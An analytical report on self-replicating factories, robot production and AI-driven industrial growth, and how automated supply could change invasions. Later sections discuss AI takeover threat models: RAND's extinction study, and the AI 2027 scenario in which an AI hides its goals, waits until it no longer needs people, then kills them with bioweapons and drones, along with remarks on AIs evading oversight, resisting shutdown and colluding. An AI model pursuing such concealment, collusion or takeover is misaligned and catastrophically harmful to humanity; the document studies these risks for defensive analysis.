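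A system also needs closure in energy and information, which means it must generate enough power to build its own replacement and must direct the work itself. A factory that makes all its own parts but takes instructions from engineers elsewhere still depends on people.

A machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own, which must also be made. Suppose a design starts with 100 parts and needs 50 new ones to make them, then 25 to make those, and so on. The total approaches 200 parts. If each round needs 90% as many new parts as the one before, the total approaches 1,000, and if each round needs just as many, the total grows without limit. Freitas and Zachary thought that the world's industry as a whole was already self-sufficient in this sense, since existing machines, with people operating them, make all the other machines. They did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy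 could be.

The amount of mining needed also depends on the local soil. If an element makes up 1% of the machines but only 0.1% of the soil, and the refinery recovers half of it, the system has to process 20 kg of soil for every kilogram of machinery. The scarcest element determines this figure if the refinery can extract the others from the same soil, so designing the machines without one rare material can greatly reduce mining.

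### Doubling time and wear

Doubling time is how long a production system needs to build a second system equal to itself. If each tonne of the system builds *b* tonnes a year and a share *w* wears out, the doubling time is

ln 2 / (*b* − *w*) years,

or about 0.69 divided by the net growth rate, provided that new machines start work immediately.

A system that builds its own mass every year doubles in 8.3 months if nothing wears out, and in 9.2 months if a tenth of it wears out each year. The same rate of wear has a much larger effect on a slow system. One that builds a fifth of its mass each year doubles in 3.5 years without wear, but takes 6.9 years if it loses a tenth annually and never doubles if it loses a fifth. Whether an early, inefficient system can grow at all may therefore depend on its durability.

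### Von Neumann's machine and NASA's factory

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to study seriously how a machine might reproduce. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the machine he imagined, which floats among spare parts and carries its instructions on a tape. It picks up parts, tests each one, and joins those it needs into a copy of itself. It then copies the tape and switches the new machine on.

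Von Neumann later worked with a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules, and proved that a pattern on the grid could build a copy of itself. The proof countered the old objection that a machine can only make something simpler than itself. But he assumed the imagined machine would have a supply of complicated parts, and making those parts takes most of an industrial economy.

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a system that would start from raw soil. Its proposed 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon and unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Robots would pave the ground with melted rock and dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. Under a roof of solar cells, separate sections would refine the soil, make parts and assemble them. The factory would need about 1.7 megawatts of power.

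The group assumed that the factory would make another 100 tons of itself in one year. They chose that period as a trial value and then estimated the machinery and power it would take. Freitas and Zachary called the component figures crude estimates.

They also calculated how fast the factory could grow. If each seed built its own copy and there was no copying in the first year, annual output would reach about 51,000 tons after ten years and 13 million after eighteen. If all the machines worked together on the next copy, each new one would start work sooner, and annual output would reach about a million tons after ten years and roughly 4 billion after eighteen. That was close to the world's industrial output when they made the calculation.

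At 96% closure, a thousand seeds would need 4,000 tons of vitamin parts, the components they cannot make themselves, from industry on Earth to make another thousand.

Limits on transport inside the factory could also slow growth. If new units can be added only at the edge, the units in the middle run out of room to build, and the total grows with the square of time instead of exponentially. Freitas and Zachary expected internal transport routes to prevent this, so the growing factory would need its own supply lines.

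The study group set out milestones toward such a factory. A system would first copy itself from ready-made parts and subassemblies, later from refined materials, and finally from raw ones. The group also accepted that a lunar factory might work better with a few people on site to handle unforeseen faults.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) applied the idea of self-copying factories to the whole economy. They expect AI to learn office work before manual work and to begin by directing human workers. Better instructions, better-run firms and former office workers moving into manual jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. After that, robots would take over the manual work and build more robots. Much later, very small machines might do the building.

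Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how long the number of robots would take to double for the first time. One starts from American manufacturers' buildings and equipment, which in 2022 were worth about twice the value the manufacturers added that year. If factories made only more factories, that stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to about a year because they expected AI to manage the work better and robots to work through the night.

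The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Allowing for the high cost of building new factories that quickly, and for cheaper labour, again gives a doubling time of about a year. The paper is a rough research note, and at one point it gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

Both estimates count output in dollars, so they assume that the economy as a whole can make everything it needs. A car factory, for example, can exchange its cars for machine tools only if somebody else makes machine tools.

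As robots become cheaper to make, they could multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but robots would also have to build power stations, which animals do not need.

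Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses better data on what industries need from one another. The US government's input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record its buildings and machines. Binder uses these tables to calculate how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work with today's production methods. His series *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds complications one after another. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years.

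| What the model includes | Present working hours | Plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Also delays in building and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Also output that people consume | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots has little effect on the doubling time because robots are a small part of what the economy has to build. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, plants running day and night could double in about a year and a half, before allowing for mining, delays and consumption. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later estimates that better production methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months.

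Today's economy could not start growing at these rates. The fastest-growing version of the economy would devote about 17% of its output to machinery, compared with 1% now, and about 20% to construction, compared with 5%. Binder calculates that electricity production would take about four years to double after full automation began, and another two to double again.

Binder's model leaves out foreign trade and assumes that machines can do every job, so it assumes full closure. It can estimate how fast a fully closed system would grow, but not whether anyone could build one.

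### Objections to the growth rates

Some critics think these growth rates ignore shortages of materials and energy. In a forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader objected that cheap robots would make land, energy and raw materials expensive. Binder tested part of this objection by assuming that each mine needed more equipment. For copper and similar metals, doubling or tripling the equipment hardly changed the growth rate, because mining is a small part of the economy.

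Energy is a bigger constraint. A fourfold larger economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Adding solar panels and batteries to Binder's day-and-night model raises the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. That calculation assumes only four hours of battery storage, which Binder agrees is not enough.

Solar panels also limit how fast a system that relies on them can grow. If a panel takes a year to collect the energy needed to make another, the number of panels can double in about eight months at best, and only if all their energy goes into making more panels. Another reader replied that some plants double within days, so future technology might do far better. That is little evidence of how fast a system using today's panels could grow.

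Long construction times need not prevent fast growth, but they force builders to plan far ahead. If a system doubles every year and a mine takes three years to open, the builders have to start work today on mines for a system eight times as large. A wrong guess about which metal will be scarce could take years to correct.

Other critics think the estimates are too low. They argue that very capable AI would invent better machines than engineers have now, perhaps based on biology, and might skip ordinary robots. This is possible, but nobody has designed such machines yet, so there are no production data on them.

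Economists who expect AI to add only a little to growth usually assume that it will automate only some jobs. Binder replies that a few jobs left for people would not limit growth much at first. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone could move to that task, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that people can switch jobs easily, which is doubtful for the most specialised work.

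The reply also separates fast growth from self-sufficiency. An economy that needs people for one task in twenty might grow very fast, but it would stop if those people left. Binder therefore makes a much stronger case for rapid growth with some human help than for machines that can do without people.

His calculation is also little help in estimating how likely any of this is, as a reader who shared Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, pointed out on the Effective Altruism Forum. Binder thinks competition between countries and companies would make growth hard to prevent, because whoever allowed the robots would soon be much richer.

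### Robots and factories in 2026

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production was growing.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
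| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These doubling times are for sales by a human-run industry, so they don't measure how fast robots could copy themselves. Humanoid sales are doubling quickly partly because production started from almost nothing. Most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work, and buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. Sales of robotic arms, which have done useful work in factories for decades, are growing slowly.

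The first part to run out would be the precision reducer, a gearbox that lets a small motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a humanoid needs six of them, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière expect production to rise. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

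Making 10 million robots a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is unlimited, and usually two years or more elsewhere. Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build robots, which could speed up production after the first few waves.

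Forecasts for later decades vary widely. According to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), the bank Morgan Stanley expects 13 million humanoids in service by 2035 and a billion by 2050, with the price falling from about $200,000 to $50,000 over that time. Binder's main estimate uses $30,000, but the difference hardly matters because his results change very little with price.

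Reliability could matter more. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor fails after a week. A robot that takes five months to earn back its cost but wears out in four cannot support a growing robot population. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* lists long running times, dexterity, safety around people and much lower costs among the things humanoids need to succeed commercially. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* describes a wide gap between what pilot projects have shown and what would be profitable at scale.

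As early as 1980, the Japanese company FANUC announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with 100 supervisors. Within five years, FANUC planned to reach $300 million of output with 200 people, less than a tenth of the usual workforce. But the plant still needed those people, as well as workers at other companies to supply it. In NASA's terms, a plant like this is a step towards the first milestone, copying itself from ready-made parts.

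Suppliers may be the hardest firms to automate. Brett Conner of the Society of Manufacturing Engineers says in CUNY's *Silicon Valley Sees America's Factories as AI's Next Proving Ground* (2026) that small and medium-sized businesses "are always lagging" in adopting new technology. These businesses often make materials and parts for larger firms, so a highly automated assembly plant can depend on many workshops where people still do most of the work.

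### Chips and memory

Advanced chips come from a few companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan. Making the most advanced ones requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, for which chipmakers have depended on a single Dutch company, ASML. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader thought chip production might well keep the economy from doubling every year. Binder replied that chips would be a small share of the economy's equipment, and that the economy could make up for long delays by building more plants. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and that his model might miss the problem by including chip production in a larger industry.

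A part can be hard to replace even if it makes up a small share of the economy. The memory shortage of 2026, which Android Authority covered that December, shows how one scarce component can hold back other products.

This shortage comes from a surge in demand, and AI data centres have been getting the memory they want while leaving less for phone buyers. A growing machine economy could prioritise its own needs in the same way, but only for parts it could make or buy.

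Chip plants also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know how to set up and fix particular machines. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this work because expanding chip production would be very profitable, and she thinks more capable AI could learn much of it by trial and error.

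### When AI might do without people

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it will never happen.

Cotra's forecast depends on AI speeding up its own development. In Planned Obsolescence she describes three stages in automating an industry. In the first, machines can barely keep it going without people. In the second, losing the people would do less harm than losing the AI. In the third, people would only get in the way. She expects AI to reach these stages in AI research before the mining, power generation and manufacturing that research depends on. According to a summary of the interview *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety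 plan is ‘use AI to make AI safe’*, she expects AI to outperform top human experts at any remote computer task in the early 2030s, and machines might then need only another year or two to run chip factories, do repairs and gather raw materials without human labour.

Lee thinks physical work will take much longer. He wrote about sidewalk delivery robots six years before the discussion, when they already seemed to work well, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company that makes them has grown a great deal, but the robots are still not everywhere. He suspects that repairs, reliability and low profits slowed their spread. Even after someone builds a robot that can do everything a person can, he expects it to take ten to twenty years to make 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

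Cotra and Lee also disagree about what robots lack. Cotra thinks the main problem is control, which better AI could solve quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are not good enough either, especially the hands. If Cotra is right, a software update could make existing robots much more useful, whereas if Lee is right, engineers still have to design new hands and joints, which factories then have to make in huge numbers.

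Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that would often be cheaper than a robot that can do everything. This would let production expand without making it self-sufficient. The remaining jobs would also be scattered around the world, since a person who repairs a machine at a Chilean mine, for example, has to be in Chile.

Cotra and Lee both accept that an AI-run economy could sustain itself with some human help long before it could do so with none. Cotra thinks a few thousand people working alongside millions of robots might eventually be enough, while Lee expects the number to be far higher. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain to find out.

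## What automated supply would change for an attacker

Suppose a state or an AI system invades with machines that can sustain themselves. How much the invasion would weaken as it advanced depends on whether the machines only carry supplies, as robots do over short distances in Ukraine, or also mine, build and repair on captured ground. The table gives a judgment on each of the main causes of decline that Clausewitz listed.

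| Cause of decline | If machines only carry supplies | If they also build their own replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from replacements | Reduced | Removed once local output covers losses |
| Garrisons | Reduced | Reduced |
| Exposed routes | Unchanged | Shorter routes, but more of them |
| Sieges | Reduced | Reduced, unless the defenders are machines too |
| Outside powers joining in | Unchanged | Unchanged or worse |
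| Stiffer resistance | Unchanged | Unchanged, but defeats do less harm to morale |
| Relaxed effort | Slightly reduced | Mostly removed |

Driverless transport would move the limit further out. In the earlier truck example, driving twenty hours a day instead of ten would push the stalling point from 250 km to 500 km, if the trucks broke down no more often per kilometre. Distance would stop mattering only if the army could make its replacements near the front.

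Along with distance, Clausewitz mentions the delay that arises when a ruler stays at home and has to exchange messages with the commander, because no commander's powers cover every case. An AI system at the front might shorten this delay by making decisions itself, though a government might not want to give it that much freedom.

Garrisons would be easier to maintain but still necessary. Clausewitz counted land as the attacker's only where the attacker kept troops in the field, in large towns or at posts along the roads. A machine can watch a road for months without food or leave, but it needs power and repairs. An attacker that wanted only minerals and energy could leave many towns alone, while one that wanted taxes or labour would still have to govern people.

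A force that made all its supplies locally could give up its supply line home, but it would have to protect the roads and power lines between its mines, refineries and factories. These routes would be shorter, but they would still run through hostile territory.

Besieging machines would not catch dysentery or strip the surrounding farms. But a fortress defended by machines with solar panels and spare parts could hold out much longer than one full of people who need food. If both sides automated, sieges could take less to sustain each day but last longer.

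Invasion would still provoke resistance. Clausewitz thought the British landings in North Holland in 1799 and on Walcheren in 1809 had increased France's total means of resistance. Defeat would not demoralize machines, though, which would remove one cause of the violent reaction Clausewitz described.

Automation would do the most to prevent a relaxation of effort at home. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. A government that no longer needed its citizens in those roles could continue a war that most of them opposed.

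### Replacing losses on the spot

A simple model shows how local production would affect the size of an invading force. The figures are illustrative. Each month the force loses a share *l* of its machines, builds a share *g* on the spot and receives *S* machines from home. It settles at

*S* / (*l* − *g*) machines.

The table assumes that the force starts with 10,000 machines, loses 10% a month and receives 1,000 a month from home.

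| Built locally each month (*g*) | Size at which it settles | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 | 14,600 | 19,500 |
| 9% | 100,000 | 20,200 | 50,800 |
| 10% | No limit | 22,000 | 70,000 |
| 12% | No limit | 26,100 | 146,900 |

Once *g* exceeds *l*, supply from home no longer limits the size of the force. While *g* is below *l*, distance still matters because it reduces deliveries from home, and halving those deliveries halves the size at which the force settles.

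The full benefits take years to appear. After one year, a force that builds 9% a month is only about 40% larger than one that builds 5%, although its eventual size is five times as great. Local production would therefore do little for an attacker hoping to win in one summer. It would do much more for a force that the enemy had cut off from deliveries. Such a force would shrink by half in less than seven months if it built nothing, but would take almost six years to do so if it built 9% a month.

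Under the model's assumption that local output grows with the force, the attacker has to keep building factories. If it built only one set of plants, which made 1,000 machines a month, and sent every machine to fight, the force would level off at 20,000, just as it would if deliveries from home doubled. To get past that limit, the attacker has to use some machines to build more plants, and those machines can't fight in the meantime.

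An enemy can raise *l* by destroying machines in the field, or lower *g* by damaging the factories or power stations needed to make more. The next table starts with a force that would settle at 100,000 machines.

| What the enemy does | Lost each month (*l*) | Built each month (*g*) | Size at which the force settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | 9% | 100,000 |
| Destroys more machines in the field | 12% | 9% | 33,300 |
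| Destroys a third of the factories | 10% | 6% | 25,000 |
| Halves the factories' electricity, and so their output | 10% | 4.5% | 18,200 |
| Destroys a third of the factories and more machines | 12% | 6% | 16,700 |

Scarce parts limit how many machines the factories can finish. At 100,000 machines, local plants would build 9,000 a month. If each one needed a control chip from elsewhere and only 4,500 arrived each month, the force would shrink to 55,000. With no chips for the local plants, it would fall back to 10,000, even at 99% closure by weight.

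Attacks could also bring a growing force back under the limit. A force that builds 12% a month and loses 10% has no ceiling, but if enemy attacks raised its losses to 15%, the force would level off at about 33,300. As with Boulding's threshold, a small change near the point of balance can have a very large effect.

### How captured land could feed the attack

An attacker could raise *g* by capturing ore, energy and working factories. If each captured district adds one percentage point to *g*, the first raises the ceiling from 10,000 machines to about 11,100, the ninth raises it from 50,000 to 100,000, and the tenth removes the ceiling. Clausewitz's warning not to count on conquered provinces fits the early districts but not the later ones.

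Mongol armies could keep going as long as they found grass. A machine force would need sunlight or fuel and a range of minerals, which exist across much more of the world than good pasture. It would also need industrial plants to turn the minerals into machines, and most captured districts would not have all the plants required.

The attacker would also no longer depend on a human population for replacements, as Germany did in 1941. Binder expects that a country with few people but an automated industrial base could field far more firepower than a much more populous country without one. Many countries have enough raw materials for this.

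An attacker with a lead in automation might not need captured land, because it could build overwhelming strength at home before it attacked. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode from the research group Forethought, discusses whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. It suggests that twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance. That estimate assumes the richer country can turn its extra output into better weapons and that its rivals don't attack first.

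These arguments apply better to a long war than to a single offensive. Even a fast builder with unlimited money needs months to build a factory, while an offensive may be over in weeks. An automated army could still outrun its supply trucks and have to stop, but it could build a new base wherever it halted, and it would not be using up a limited number of recruits. The attack would therefore still have a culminating point, but the culminating point of victory might disappear.

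### Why the limit might remain

An attack can damage the territory it is meant to capture. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) includes a model of an invasion in which a stronger attack does more damage. Suppose the land is worth 100, and each unit of attacking strength costs 1 and destroys 0.5 of the land's value. A successful attack of 40 units leaves land worth 80, for a net gain of 40. Above about 67 units, even a successful attack produces a net loss. A defender with the same unit cost could justify spending up to 100 to keep the land undamaged.

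This gives the defender an advantage that doesn't depend on distance. It would be smaller if the attacker mainly wanted ore, which survives bombing much better than a chip plant. Defenders can also wreck their own industry when they retreat, as Soviet railway workers did with their depots in 1941.

War also uses up output that could have built more factories. Binder calculates that an automated economy would double roughly every year if it reinvested all its output, but every 20 months if it reinvested only half. Suppose two equal states automate at the same time, and one spends half its output on a war and reinvests the rest, while the other stays neutral and reinvests everything. After five years the attacker would be eight times its original size and the neutral state about 32 times, making the neutral state about four times as large as the attacker. The attacker would have to capture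 a great deal of working industry to make up the difference.

Other states might not wait that long. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* suggests that China might give in, negotiate or strike American data centres if it expected the United States to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) three months ahead of it. A country that expected a rival's robot factories to outgrow everyone else's would face a similar choice, and would have its best chance of stopping the rival early on.

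Defenders can automate too, but growth on both sides might not cancel out. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's 2019 review of how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. The results varied widely between kinds of conflict, and some technologies, such as missiles, probably favoured the attacker.

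If missiles favour whoever fires them, they would also threaten the invader's new factories. A mine or power station can't move, and Ukraine's drones already reach refineries deep inside Russia. The invader could build many small plants or build underground, but both would probably lower *g*.

A swarm of defending drones might protect such a plant. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) simulated swarm attacks on a single high-value target, including one with 2,066 attackers and 200 defenders. The defence went sharply from failure to success as the number of defenders rose. The number of defenders needed depended on how the researchers modelled losses and on how effective each side's weapons were. If real swarms behave this way, a modest improvement in the attacker's weapons could expose a plant that had seemed safe.

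For an automated invader, the distance it had advanced would matter less and its ability to protect its factories would matter more. The defender would also have to protect its factories, but they would already be running when the war began.

### Killing without conquest

In 2025 RAND published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. It began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one involving nuclear weapons, disease or climate change.

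The team concluded that even launching all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to kill them another way.

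Climate change could cause extinction if an AI secretly arranged the production of a few hundred megatons of extremely strong greenhouse gases, which is less than the weight of plastic people make in a year. The gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years and make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would succeed in causing human extinction only if it aimed to do so, controlled key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept working after the people who maintained it had died. The last requirement is Cotra's test of self-sufficiency. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's argument that, if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

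This dependence gives an AI that wants to survive a reason not to attack too early. It offers less protection against an AI that does not care about its own survival, or against people who use AI to kill. It also would not prevent a catastrophe that killed billions and left some survivors.

Supply matters little to a single massive strike, whether by missile or disease, because the attacker can prepare everything beforehand. An attack with greenhouse gases would need large chemical plants for a long time before it succeeded, but people would still be alive to run them during that time. After their release, the gases would need no further supply.

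Hunting scattered survivors, by contrast, could take years, and most of the work would come after society had collapsed. Suppose each drone can search 100 square kilometres a day. The world has about 135 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, so 1,000 drones would need 3.7 years to search it once. If 10% of them failed each month and nobody replaced them, they would search less than a quarter of that land before the fleet was gone.

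An attacker could stockpile more drones instead of making replacements. In this example, 5,000 drones could search all the land once in about 22 months, but only 500 would be left by then. Survivors could move, hide underground or go to sea, so one search would probably not find everyone. The drones would also need charging and repair throughout. A stockpile can support a search of known length, but a search that might go on for decades needs working power stations and factories.

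An attacker could also combine methods. The report suggests that a pathogen might not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Either would shorten the search for survivors, though the nuclear strikes would require the attacker to know where they were.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND's study looked at events in the wrong order. Attackers usually take control of people without killing most of them. It gives the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. An AI that had gained control this way could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

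This is a strong objection to judging the danger only by how many people one attack could kill. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and Germany then had to occupy the country. An AI would also need a way to enforce its control. It might persuade or pay people to do this and keep its power stations running, so at first it could manage without robots. If it later tried to kill those people too, it would need machines to replace them.

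Current AI systems cannot do this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut them down.

The kind of robots people build could also affect the risk. RAND warned in a separate paper that very capable AI combined with agile, dexterous robots could create a "systemic vulnerability", and recommended making robots more specialised. For example, a robot that can only weld car doors would be little use to an AI that had to repair a power station.

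### The robot economy in *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story with two endings about how superhuman AI might develop. In the ending where the United States keeps racing China, the leading AI hides goals that its makers did not intend.

In this story, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans the factories and the governments waive most regulations. Human workers build the first plants, following instructions the AI sends to their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. On their own, the zones would double in about a year, and trade with the rest of the economy makes them grow faster.

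That doubling time is based partly on car factories, which reportedly produce roughly their own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison leaves out the factories' suppliers, though the story does deal with raw materials. The zones draw on the human economy at first, and they build mining robots and solar panels before they outgrow it.

The story's rate of a million robots a month in 2028 is ambitious, and higher than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids in 2030. The two rates are not fully comparable, since the story includes other kinds of robots and assumes that superintelligent AI designs and manages everything.

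By early 2030 the robots have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, and the AI gets permission to expand into areas where people live. A few months later it secretly spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors.

The attacker in *AI 2027* never has to advance along a supply line. People give it land, labour and materials, and it attacks only after it can do without them. By then it meets RAND's requirement that an AI be able to continue without people, and its drones are already close to the survivors. Clausewitz treated help from the inhabitants as an exception for an invader. The attack in *AI 2027* depends almost entirely on such help, so the time to stop the attacker is while it still needs it.

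Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the attacker's abilities grow enormously in the AI 2027 story while everyone else's stay about the same. He thinks that a world able to turn forests into factories by 2030 could also put air filters, germ-killing lamps and virus detectors in its buildings. Kokotajlo (2025) reproduced Buterin's essay and answered it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

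Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that stronger immune defences could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut it by a factor of 18, so a disease that each patient would otherwise pass to 15 people would reach fewer than one on average and die out. These figures are rough guesses, and the measures would do nothing against armed drones. But Buterin argues that even a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

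Buterin's defence works only if the attacking AI does not control local security everywhere, cannot disable every defence by hacking, and has not persuaded people they need no protection. Kokotajlo doubts these conditions would hold, because by then one AI, or a few working together, would have too much power. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for friendly AIs to overcome, though the result might be a messy war instead of the quick victory in the story.

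Tom Davidson, co-author of *The Industrial Explosion*, replied that six months seemed manageable, because factories and other physical infrastructure would take years to spread. Slow construction would give defenders time to catch up, but only if they had a capable AI on their side. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought that if none of several superintelligent AIs shared human goals, they would probably cooperate against people and divide what they took.
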